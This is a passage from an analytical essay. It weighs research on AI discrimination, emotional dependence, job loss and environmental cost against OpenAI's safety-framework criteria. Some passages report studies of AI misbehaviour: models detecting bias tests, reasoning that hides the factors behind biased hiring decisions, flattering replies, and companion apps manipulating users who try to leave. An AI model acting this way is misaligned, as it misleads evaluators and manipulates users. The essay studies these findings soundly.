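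In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested one version of the claim that attention to one kind of harm reduces attention to another. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants in the United States. The second, that May, had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. The third, in June, had 4,800 in the United States.

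Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ between groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how much they would matter. The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third.

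The table shows how the same headlines affected people's ratings of AI's immediate risks. The last column reflects the researchers' adjusted significance tests.

| Rating of immediate risks | Experiment | Change | Scale | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | +0.18 | 1 to 5 | Strong |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | +0.12 | 1 to 5 | Weak |
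| Likelihood | Second | +0.36 | 1 to 10 | Weak |
| Likelihood | Third | +0.07 | 1 to 10 | None |
| Impact | Second | −0.42 | 1 to 10 | Borderline |
| Impact | Third | +0.11 | 1 to 10 | None |

The only result that suggests distraction is the fall in perceived impact in the second experiment, which did not recur in the larger third one. Participants also consistently thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. This is good evidence that reading about catastrophe doesn't make the public stop caring about bias or job loss. The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites this finding to support the broader claim that worries about AI usually reinforce each other.

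However, the experiments are poor evidence about safety frameworks. Hoes and Gilardi tested whether attention to catastrophes distracts people from present harms, while the dilution argument is that adding present harms would draw attention away from catastrophes. They also measured opinions after a few minutes of reading, whereas a framework competes for budgets and senior staff over several years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that their finding leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It contrasts the finding with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

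There is a little evidence about the reverse effect. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rises when the messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. Drawing attention to present harms might therefore increase public support for controlling AI in general. But the aim of the research was to mobilise the public, and people who become worried about their jobs will not necessarily support more testing for biological weapons.

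*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) requires evidence for each step in the claim that existential risk is a distraction. For instance, critics say that talk of existential risk increased investment in AI, but the success of ChatGPT may explain both the investment and the talk. Developers who warn of dilution should meet the same standard by showing that work on an excluded harm takes people or time away from work on catastrophes, and that the catastrophe work therefore suffers.

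Adding some harms to a safety framework could plausibly draw effort away from existing assessments, but adding others would not. Forecasting job loss across an economy would be a large new project. But OpenAI already runs tests for emotional reliance, and the people qualified to interpret them are mostly not the ones who assess pathogens. Publishing a minimum score would take little time, and the main drawback for the company would be any releases it had to delay.

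## What controlled experiments show about discrimination and emotional dependence

Some of OpenAI's criteria depend on facts that experiments can help establish, such as whether a model causes a harm and whether a test can detect it before release. Researchers have run many experiments on discrimination and a few on emotional dependence. Discrimination is easier to study because a researcher can change one detail of a job application and see at once whether the model's decision changes. Emotional dependence takes longer to develop, and people decide how much they talk to a chatbot.

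### How paired tests work

In a study published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with typically white names received 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names. Researchers now use the same method, called a paired test, on AI models. They write an application, copy it, change only the name or a stated characteristic such as race, and ask the model to judge both versions. If the model consistently favours one version, the change must be the cause.

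Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, built 24,024 pairs of candidates for real American job adverts and asked each model whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model from OpenAI, gave both candidates the same answer in 22,628 pairs. It invited only the candidate with a white-sounding name in 953 pairs, and only the candidate with a Black-sounding name in 443. The invitation rate was therefore 2.12 percentage points higher for candidates with white-sounding names, or (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024.

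Models also sometimes change their answers when given the same input twice. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite research that found background rates of 2.5% to 23.7% across six models. So if swapping a patient's gender changes 10% of a model's decisions, the model may be inconsistent rather than biased. To show bias, researchers have to find that the changes favour one group or happen more often than the background rate.

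*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) applies the method to mortgage lending. It uses 1,500 constructed pairs of applications that match on income, credit score and loan size but differ in whether the applicant's name suggests a Black or a white American.

### Hiring and lending

Gao and colleagues tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured white candidates, by more than the 1.6-point gap that other economists had found in a field experiment at 108 large American companies. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black candidates, by between 0.4 and 3.0 points, and four showed no reliable difference. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men, while ten of twelve later models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

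A model that favours Black or female candidates still discriminates against other candidates. Gao and colleagues think developers may have overcorrected in training and later made more precise corrections. GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, showed no racial or gender gap. But GLM-5.1, another recent model, still favoured Black candidates by 1.6 points.

These tests used short, simple prompts, which may hide some of the bias. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) confirmed that models showed almost no bias in a simple test when told not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks then kept that instruction and added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and culture. One model's gap in favour of Black candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points, and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google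 developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Removing the phrases about diversity from the company description made little difference.

Karvonen and Marks also looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's race or gender changed. The model's written reasoning never mentioned either. An employer who read these explanations would have seen no sign of the bias, which only a statistical test could reveal.

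The wording of a job advert can also change the direction of a model's bias. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that models favoured non-white candidates when the advert used inclusive language and disadvantaged them when it used language about cultural fit. A developer can't foresee every advert, which supports the argument that discrimination depends partly on how a model is used.

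The most recent of these hiring studies found the least bias. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models had to rate, accept or rank applicants for jobs, loans and urgent medical care. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups or genders showed a reliable difference after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Black job applicants got ratings 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, but this difference was not reliable after the correction.

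Vohra and Ravikiran also tested whether their method could detect bias, by adding an artificial disparity to some of the rankings. They recovered 0.48 of a disparity of 0.50, but they couldn't reliably detect one of 0.10. Their study is therefore good evidence against large disparities in these models under these conditions, but weaker evidence against small ones.

Another difficulty is that models can often tell when someone is testing them for bias. Vohra and Ravikiran gave models applications that were identical except for the names, and later asked what the request had been for. The models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. When the researchers disguised the test by varying the applicants' qualifications, the models rarely described it that way, and the researchers still found no reliable racial gap. This makes it less likely that the models were fair only because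 they recognised the test. However, the disguised test is harder to build, and a developer who wanted a flattering result could use the obvious one.

Newer models may be fairer, or the test may have left out the details that bring out the bias. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, much like the simple ones in which Karvonen and Marks had found little bias. Testing the 2026 models with the more realistic prompts would do much to settle the question.

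Karvonen and Marks also found a remedy, though employers mostly can't apply it themselves. They identified how a model represented race and gender by comparing its internal activity when it read about people of different races and genders. They then shifted that activity to a neutral midpoint while the model worked, which reduced every gap they tested to below 2.5 points. Two of the four models lost almost none of their general ability, while the worst affected lost 3.7 points on a standard knowledge test. Employers who use a model over the internet can't access its internals, so only the developer could make this change to the leading commercial models. This is a good reason not to leave preventing discrimination entirely to the companies that use the models.

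### Medical advice

Young and Matthews tested 17 models on descriptions of patients in pain, changing the patient's race and sex through explicit labels or names. In the larger of their two studies, none of 1,386 comparisons showed a reliable difference. Average pain ratings for different groups were within one point of each other on a 0-to-10 scale.

The results for opioids were less certain. The first study, which covered four models, couldn't rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points in how often the models recommended a strong opioid. A gap that large would matter a great deal to patients, so the study's failure to find bias isn't proof that there is none.

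The models differed much more from one another, so a hospital's choice of model could matter more to a patient's pain treatment than the patient's race. One version chose the high opioid dose for a white male patient in 6% of responses and another did so in 93%, though some of the variation may come from differences in software and prompt format.

In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper, Omar and colleagues found much larger differences between groups. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million responses. According to the summary in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, models recommended a mental health assessment six to seven times as often for some patients labelled LGBTQIA+ as for others. The models also recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes.

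The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Young and Matthews varied only race and sex, while the most striking results from Omar and colleagues concern sexuality, gender identity and income. Developers have faced years of criticism over racial and gender bias, and may have trained their models to avoid these biases while doing less about bias against other groups. If so, a company that tested only for the best-known biases would get a misleadingly good result.

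### Whether human reviewers correct the bias

OpenAI's usage policy relies on human review to protect people from automated decisions about jobs, housing and credit. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how well such review works. They asked 528 people in the United States to choose three of five job candidates within four minutes. Four candidates were qualified, of whom two were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unqualified and was included to check that participants were paying attention. Participants first chose without help and then with recommendations from a simulated AI system, whose bias the researchers controlled.

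The table gives the results for high-status jobs, such as construction manager. Participants had to pick an odd number of people, so anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate favoured one group or the other.

| Recommendations from the simulated AI | Share of recommendations favouring white candidates | Estimated chance that a participant favoured white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 49% |
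| Unbiased | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately biased towards non-white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Only white candidates recommended | 100% | 90% |
| Only non-white candidates recommended | 0% | 9% |

Participants copied moderate bias in the recommendations almost exactly and resisted extreme bias only a little. Even those who thought the recommendations were poor often followed them. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand seemed to help somewhat, but the evidence for this is weak.

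The participants were paid volunteers with about a minute for each qualified résumé, and nobody lost a job because of their choices. Professional recruiters may do better. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 searches for candidates at Denmark's largest job portal. Candidate lists were fairest to both genders when recruiters looked at the AI system's recommendations and then searched for more people themselves. The AI's own lists were less fair than the lists recruiters made without it.

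This is encouraging, but it wasn't a randomised experiment. Recruiters chose when to look at the recommendations, perhaps more often for some kinds of job than others. The system was also a specialised matching tool, not a chatbot. Most importantly, the portal hid candidates' names, photographs and genders from recruiters, whereas Wilson and colleagues made race easy to see. Human review may work when reviewers have time, search for themselves and can't see whom the AI favours, but simply requiring human review doesn't guarantee any of these conditions.

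### Discrimination and the five criteria

| Criterion | Does discrimination meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Partly | Models can treat people unequally and reviewers can copy them, but no experiment follows the path as far as severe harm |
| Measurable | Mostly | Paired tests are cheap and precise, but one result applies only to similar prompts and groups |
| Severe | Probably not in hiring; unknown in medicine | The gaps in hiring are too small to reach OpenAI's bar, and the medical studies did not measure injuries |
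| Net new | Doubtful | Employers discriminated before AI, and the recent gaps are often of similar size |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Mostly not | Developers can correct a biased model, though some patients could suffer permanent harm first |

Paired tests can't show how many decisions AI makes or influences, so any estimate of severity needs some invented numbers. Suppose that models screen 100 million job applications a year from a group they disfavour, with a gap of 1 percentage point. The group loses 1 million callbacks, or 100,000 jobs if one callback in ten leads to a job. If each lost job costs the applicant $10,000 before they find another, the total loss is $1 billion. With a gap of 15 points, the largest that Karvonen and Marks report, it would be $15 billion. Both totals are below OpenAI's threshold, which is in the hundreds of billions, and part of the loss would be a gain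 for whoever got the job instead.

Serious harm from discrimination is harder to rule out in medicine. If many hospitals relied on the same model in emergencies, a small gap between groups in the care it recommended could seriously injure thousands of people. Nobody has measured this, but the recent results on race and sex are mostly reassuring.

The novelty criterion is also less clear than the table suggests. A prejudiced manager affects one company's applicants, while a popular model could reject the same person at hundreds of companies. The scale of the harm could therefore be new even if the size of each gap is not. Most paired tests measure one decision at a time, so they can't show whether a model repeatedly rejects the same people.

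Under its own criteria, OpenAI can therefore justify leaving hiring discrimination out of its tracked categories mainly by arguing that the harm isn't severe enough. It can't argue that the harm is unmeasurable, because outside researchers have already run these tests on its models.

### The trial by MIT and OpenAI

Experiments on emotional dependence have to measure effects on people as well as the model's behaviour. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day during a four-week randomised trial. Four of the eleven researchers worked at OpenAI, so the company was already studying emotional dependence before it revised its framework in April 2025.

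The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice. They also assigned each person to talk about personal subjects, such as what they were grateful for, about impersonal ones, such as the history of technology, or about anything they liked. This made nine combinations. Participants answered questionnaires on four outcomes:

- loneliness, on a scale from 1 to 4
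- how much they socialised with other people, from 0 to 5
- emotional dependence on the chatbot, from 1 to 5, including distress at being separated from it
- problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad effects on the person's life.

The trial assigned participants to versions at random, so a consistent difference between the groups would show that the version caused it. In the revised account of the trial, Fang and colleagues found that neither the type of voice nor the subject of conversation had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes.

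The first version of the paper had reported that people who used voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who used text. That comparison adjusted for how long each person talked, but the assigned version affected talking time. People with the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 minutes for text. Adjusting for something the assignment changed can create a misleading difference between groups, so there was already reason to treat the earlier finding with caution.

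Fang and colleagues found that, in every condition, people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent at the end of the month, socialised less and reported more problematic use. The researchers didn't assign people to heavy or light use, so this pattern doesn't prove that heavy use is harmful. Lonely people may turn to a chatbot more often, the chatbot may make them lonelier, or both.

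The researchers allowed for how lonely each person was at the start, which makes it less likely that the heavy users were lonelier to begin with. But a break-up in the second week might have led someone to talk to the chatbot more and also made them lonelier. OpenAI acknowledges in its account of the trial that these links are not causal. A better test would be to ask a random half of heavy users to cut down and see whether they felt better.

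The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the four weeks, but the time of year might explain both changes. The average participant talked for only 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28. The study therefore provides little evidence about people who spend hours a day with a chatbot, who are the most likely to become dependent.

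### Companion chatbots and flattery

Another trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), did include people who weren't using a chatbot. It assigned some participants to chat with an AI companion for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks, and others to play word games. The chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with other people. But its users reported a stronger wish for social contact in the first two weeks, which might be a good sign or might mean the chatbot left them unsatisfied.

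*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises the same trial and adds that, four weeks after it ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. This is a reason not to assume that companion chatbots are inherently addictive. But the trial had only 183 participants, about 90 in each group, so it would often have missed an effect smaller than 0.4 standard deviations, which is large enough to matter if millions of people use these products. People assigned a companion may also become less attached to it than people who seek one out.

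Experiments that vary how a chatbot behaves have found clearer effects. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compares flattering replies with less flattering ones in conversations about personal conflicts. People who got the flattering replies rated themselves 1.43 points less willing to repair the relationship and 2.12 points more convinced that they were in the right. They also trusted the chatbot more, thought its answers were better and were more likely to want to use it again.

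These results show that a model's behaviour can affect how people treat each other. They are less informative about dependence, despite the paper's title, since someone may want to use a helpful product again without being dependent on it. The researchers also measured intentions, which people don't always act on.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit of six companion apps. When a user tried to say goodbye, five of them used emotional manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting that the user would miss out on something. In an experiment with members of the general public, these tactics significantly increased engagement.

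These findings help explain why a company can't rely on customer satisfaction to detect the problem. Users in OpenAI's small trial liked the sycophantic version of GPT-4o that the company later withdrew. People in the flattery experiment also gave better ratings to the replies that made them less willing to apologise, which shows that the preference wasn't limited to one update. A company that trains or selects its models for approval and repeat visits may make them more flattering without meaning to. Correcting this would reduce engagement somewhat, which gives the company a commercial reason not to investigate closely.

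### Emotional dependence and the five criteria

Flattery and manipulation by chatbots could plausibly lead to severe harm, but experiments support only the early steps. Flattery increases users' trust and their wish to return, and manipulative replies to a goodbye keep them talking. No trial has shown that longer use then makes people dependent, or that dependence leads to serious injury, so evidence for those steps has to come from other sources.

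Emotional dependence partly meets the criterion of being measurable. Researchers have questionnaires for users, and OpenAI has tests for a model's replies, but researchers have not established a link between the two. Fang and colleagues found that the chatbot behaved differently across the conditions of their trial, yet the participants' outcomes did not differ significantly. A model could therefore do worse on a test of its replies without making its users more dependent, at least over four weeks of light use. Flattery is easier to test, because a developer can give two versions of a model to randomly chosen users and compare the effects within days.

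**Severe.** Whether the harm is severe is unknown, and trials of this size can't settle it. An average effect close to zero could hide serious harm to a few people. Even if none of the 981 participants had come to serious harm, the true rate over four weeks could have been as high as about 3 in 1,000, or 300,000 people among 100 million users. The real figure may be far lower, but the trial can't rule out a number well above OpenAI's threshold of thousands of grave injuries.

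The evidence is mixed on whether emotional dependence is a "net new" harm. People formed attachments to companion apps before 2021, the date OpenAI uses for comparison, and the result on word games suggests that simpler products can be at least as habit-forming. But current models are much better at conversation, and no trial has compared them with the chatbots of 2021.

**Instantaneous or irremediable.** Dependence usually develops gradually, and many people could probably recover by using the chatbot less, but none of the trials lasted long enough to show how often people recover. Suicide is irreversible, but researchers can't ethically run an experiment to test whether a chatbot makes it more likely.

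Experimental evidence alone doesn't clearly establish that emotional dependence meets any of the five criteria, or that it fails most of them. This uncertainty is a reasonable argument against a strict release gate today, and a much better argument for making emotional dependence one of OpenAI's Research Categories.

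## What employment, energy and usage records show

Researchers rely on payrolls, electricity figures and records of how people use chatbots to study how many people have lost work because of AI and how much pollution it causes. Experiments can show how a model treats a job applicant, but they can't answer these larger questions. The records also cover far more people than any experiment. But nobody assigned AI to some workers or towns at random, so it is harder to tell what AI caused.

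### How payroll studies work

Payroll records show how many people a company employs, but not why it didn't hire more, so economists compare occupations. They score each occupation's exposure to AI, meaning how much of its work a language model could do or speed up. Software development and customer service score high, and bricklaying scores low. Economists then track employment in high- and low-exposure occupations, starting before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022.

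If employment in occupations exposed to AI falls behind employment in less exposed ones, AI may be the reason. Comparing the two groups largely removes the effect of anything that hits all occupations equally, but not of other things that hit the exposed ones harder. High interest rates, for example, might hurt software companies more than hospitals.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from ADP, a payroll company. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes 3.5 to 5 million full-time American workers each month. They find no sign of widespread job loss. Employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 4% between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with about 6% across the whole sample.

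Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. The researchers report a gap of 19%, which is how far employment in the exposed occupations fell relative to the others. They found no comparable gap among experienced workers.

The first version of the study, in August 2025, gave a figure of 13%, but it used a different calculation that adjusted for events at individual firms. By the simpler measure, the gap was already 15% in July 2025, so it has grown by 4 percentage points since then, not 6.

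The gap arose because companies hired fewer young people into exposed occupations, not because young workers left or lost their jobs at a faster rate than before. This matters for policy because laws on layoffs do not help people who were never hired.

### Whether AI caused the gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators, not as estimates of what AI caused. They adjusted for several other explanations. The table compares the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, using a sample of firms that goes back to 2018.

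| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, ages 22 to 25 | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 percentage points | Strong |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points | Strong |
| Working from home | 15 points | Strong |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9 points | Weak |
| All three | 8 points | None |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) argues that rates affect employment in general but poorly explain a decline concentrated in entry-level hiring. The gap also kept growing long after rates peaked.

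Education is a much bigger problem for the study. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, so if demand for young graduates fell for some other reason, it would look like an effect of AI. But AI may be reducing demand for graduates because it can do the kind of work they learn at university. In that case, adjusting for education would hide part of AI's effect. The payroll data can't show which explanation is right.

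There are two further reasons for caution. Exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged during the pandemic, although they had returned to roughly their earlier positions by November 2022. The gap is larger in the ADP sample, which has few very small firms, than in national surveys.

The best evidence that AI is involved in the fall in young workers' employment comes from data on how people use Anthropic's Claude. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people hand tasks over to the model, and didn't fall in the same way where people mostly use it to help with their own work. It's hard to see why interest rates or remote work would produce that pattern.

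Other American data are mixed. In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland commentary, Kaymak (2026) found that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. As in the payroll study, people were taking longer to find new jobs rather than losing jobs faster.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in unemployment in the summer of 2026. Recent graduates did not do significantly worse than older graduates or young people without degrees. The result held even when the researchers also counted people who wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed, which added nearly 2 points to the rate. The two studies can both be right, because Kaymak compared occupations while Fairlie and Wu compared groups of people, and a graduate who can't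 find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop isn't unemployed.

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports a much larger figure from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two organisations that study or promote employment. They calculated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its pace from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. But a trend line is a weak basis for comparison. Companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, and the researchers mention this and interest rates as possible causes.

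### Studies that found little effect

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, had data on who used AI, which the payroll study lacked. In late 2024, they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, such as accounting, journalism and customer support. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours and compared people who used chatbots with similar people who didn't, before and after chatbots arrived.

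Two years after ChatGPT's launch, chatbot use had no detectable effect on average earnings or hours, and the researchers could rule out effects larger than 2%. But at workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks because of them, and most users spent any time they saved on other parts of their job.

Early-career employment in occupations exposed to AI fell in Denmark too, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not cut back on young workers more than other workplaces did. This is strong evidence against the simplest explanation of the American figures, that a company adopts a chatbot and then needs fewer junior staff.

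The Danish evidence doesn't rule out every role for AI. Suppose two banks stop hiring trainees because they expect AI to do the work soon, but only one has bought a chatbot. Comparing them would show no difference in hiring, even though the expectation of AI was the reason in both cases. The Danish records also stop in December 2024, before companies could hand long tasks to AI agents as they do now, so they are better evidence about early chatbots than about the models developers are releasing today.

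According to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, the Budget Lab at Yale examined how the mix of occupations across the United States changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. It found broad stability, whereas the share of people in the most vulnerable jobs should have shrunk if AI were replacing workers on a large scale. In an update on 14 October 2026, the lab again found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, as EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* reports.

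This doesn't contradict the finding on young workers, because people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and a serious problem for them could barely affect a national total. Overall, there is fairly good evidence that AI has not caused mass unemployment. There is a reasonable but unproven case that AI has made starting a career harder for some young people.

### Call centres

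Call centres should be among the first workplaces to lose jobs to chatbots, which are best at answering routine questions. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, estimates that the industry's worldwide headcount is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount has fallen year on year for eight consecutive quarters, after more than a decade without a year-on-year fall. The decline began in rich countries.

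In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to grow in step with other office work. Since ChatGPT's launch, it has stalled or fallen while other white-collar work has kept growing, so a general economic slowdown is a less likely cause. Of the workers there who left call centres for other jobs, only 10.8% moved into better-paid fields such as technical support or software. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

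In the Philippines, employment in the industry is growing. *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026) reports that the industry's association counted 1.68 million full-time employees in June 2026, an increase of 4%, or about 60,000 people. The association has an interest in presenting a healthy industry, and its count includes other outsourced office work. But employment can grow in one country while it falls worldwide, so the two sets of figures are compatible. Companies may even be moving calls to the Philippines to save money, which is also why others are buying chatbots.

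The economist J.C. Punongbayan points out in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) that AI can displace workers even while total employment grows. Firms can cut some jobs while adding others, and they might have hired more without AI. In one study he cites, AI assistance helped support workers resolve 15% more problems an hour. A firm could use that gain to win more clients or to serve its existing ones with fewer people.

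The Philippine outsourcing industry as a whole grew by 3.7% in 2025. It would have to grow by about 9.6% a year to meet its original target of 2.5 million workers by 2028, and it has since lowered its best-case target to 2.14 million. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that the industry's export revenue is still rising while job growth slows. AI could produce that pattern, but so could overoptimistic planning or American proposals to discourage companies from moving call centres abroad.

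### The cost of a query and the cost of the industry

People who argue about AI's environmental impact often use correct figures for different things. Those who call it trivial usually mean the impact of one question to a chatbot, while those who call it enormous usually mean that of all the world's data centres.

In August 2025, Google published a detailed estimate of the energy and water its Gemini chatbot uses and the emissions it causes. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that a median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity, about as much as nine seconds of television, and 0.26 millilitres of water, or about five drops. It caused 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide emissions. These figures include idle machines and cooling, which many estimates leave out. In *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI's chief executive,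 Sam Altman (2025), gave a similar figure of 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT query, but did not explain how the company had calculated it.

A median is a poor guide to the most demanding prompts, and Google's covers only text, not video. Google also reduced its emissions figure to reflect its purchases of clean energy, and didn't count the water that power stations use. The French developer Mistral AI (2025) reported much higher figures in *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI*: 1.14 grams of emissions and 45 millilitres of water for a reply of about a page. Some of the difference must come from the models and the electricity supply, but much of it probably comes from what each company counted.

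Training a model uses far more energy than answering a question, but developers train each model only once. Meta (2024) reported in its Llama 3.1 model card that training the largest version took about 31 million hours of chip time, at 700 watts per chip. That comes to about 21.6 million kilowatt-hours, enough for roughly 2,000 American homes for a year. Meta put the emissions at 8,930 tonnes, before counting its clean-energy purchases. Developers seldom publish such figures for their newest models, which may have used much more energy.

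The usual source for the whole build-out is the International Energy Agency's report *Energy and AI* (2025), which covers all data centres, including those that store photographs or run websites. The table compares the three scales.

| Scale | Electricity | Carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|
| One median Gemini text prompt | 0.00024 kilowatt-hours | 0.03 grams |
| Training the largest Llama 3.1 model | 21.6 million kilowatt-hours | 8,930 tonnes |
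| All data centres worldwide in 2024 | 415 billion kilowatt-hours | About 180 million tonnes |

Data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. The International Energy Agency expected their consumption to more than double by 2030, mainly because of AI, to about 945 billion kilowatt-hours a year, slightly more than Japan uses now. The agency also estimated that data centres use about 560 billion litres of water a year, including the water needed to generate their electricity.

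The energy used per chatbot query, multiplied by the number of queries, comes to far less than these totals. OpenAI told Axios in July 2025 that ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion prompts a day. At 0.34 watt-hours each, they would use about 310 million kilowatt-hours a year, which is less than 0.1% of what all data centres used in 2024.

Data centres' total electricity use is large partly because most of their work in 2024 had nothing to do with AI, and partly because AI does much more than answer short questions. Companies also train models, run experiments, generate video and increasingly use agents that call a model repeatedly. Suppose an agent calls a model 1,000 times to complete a task, at 0.3 watt-hours a call, and 100 million people each give agents ten such tasks a day. That would take about 110 billion kilowatt-hours a year, more than a quarter of what all data centres used in 2024.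 These numbers are invented, but they show how the total could become large even if each call uses little electricity.

Greater efficiency doesn't necessarily stop total electricity use from rising. Google reported that the energy used by a median Gemini prompt fell by a factor of 33 in a year. Yet its data centres used 27% more electricity in 2024, about 31 billion kilowatt-hours in total, according to its 2025 environmental report. When a service becomes cheaper to run, companies can afford to put it in more products, and people use it more.

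### Air pollution in Memphis and votes on data centres

Worldwide averages don't show how a data centre affects the people who live near it. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI opened a data centre called Colossus in South Memphis, Tennessee, near mostly Black neighbourhoods that already had a lot of industrial pollution. xAI brought in gas turbines because the local grid couldn't supply enough power at first. In the spring of 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, counted 35 turbines in aerial photographs and objected that xAI had no air permit. The company and local officials had treated the turbines as temporary and therefore exempt from needing one.

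In July 2025 the county health department gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines. Each year, the permit allowed the turbines to emit up to 87 tons of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and irritate the lungs, and nearly 10 tons of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. In August, *Time* magazine reported that University of Tennessee researchers had found that peak nitrogen dioxide levels near the site were 79% higher than before xAI arrived. The city's air tests had found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they covered, but the law centre criticised the city for not measuring ozone.

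The pollution from the turbines is well documented, but its effect on anyone's health is much less certain. The harm also had little to do with the model xAI was training, since a different model would have caused just as much local pollution in Memphis. Training the same model at a site with a good grid connection would have caused far less.

Local voters have become a more serious obstacle to data centres than any company's safety framework. On 3 November 2026, residents in ten states voted on 41 measures to restrict construction, according to a CNBC count reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). The industry lost almost all of them. Its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, 2026), which reports that opponents were worried about electricity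 bills, water and air pollution.

These votes show that people object to having a data centre nearby, but they don't measure the damage one would do. The places that held votes were probably those where opposition was strongest. Still, the votes are further evidence that local institutions can stop a project. Blocking a project in one town does little about carbon emissions, because the developer can build in another.

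### Job loss and environmental cost under the five criteria

| Criterion | Job loss | Environmental cost |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes, though the evidence so far is about hiring and its cause is disputed | Yes |
| Measurable | Poorly, since no test of a model predicts how many people employers will hire | Mostly, since a developer can meter its electricity, but the harm depends on the source of the power |
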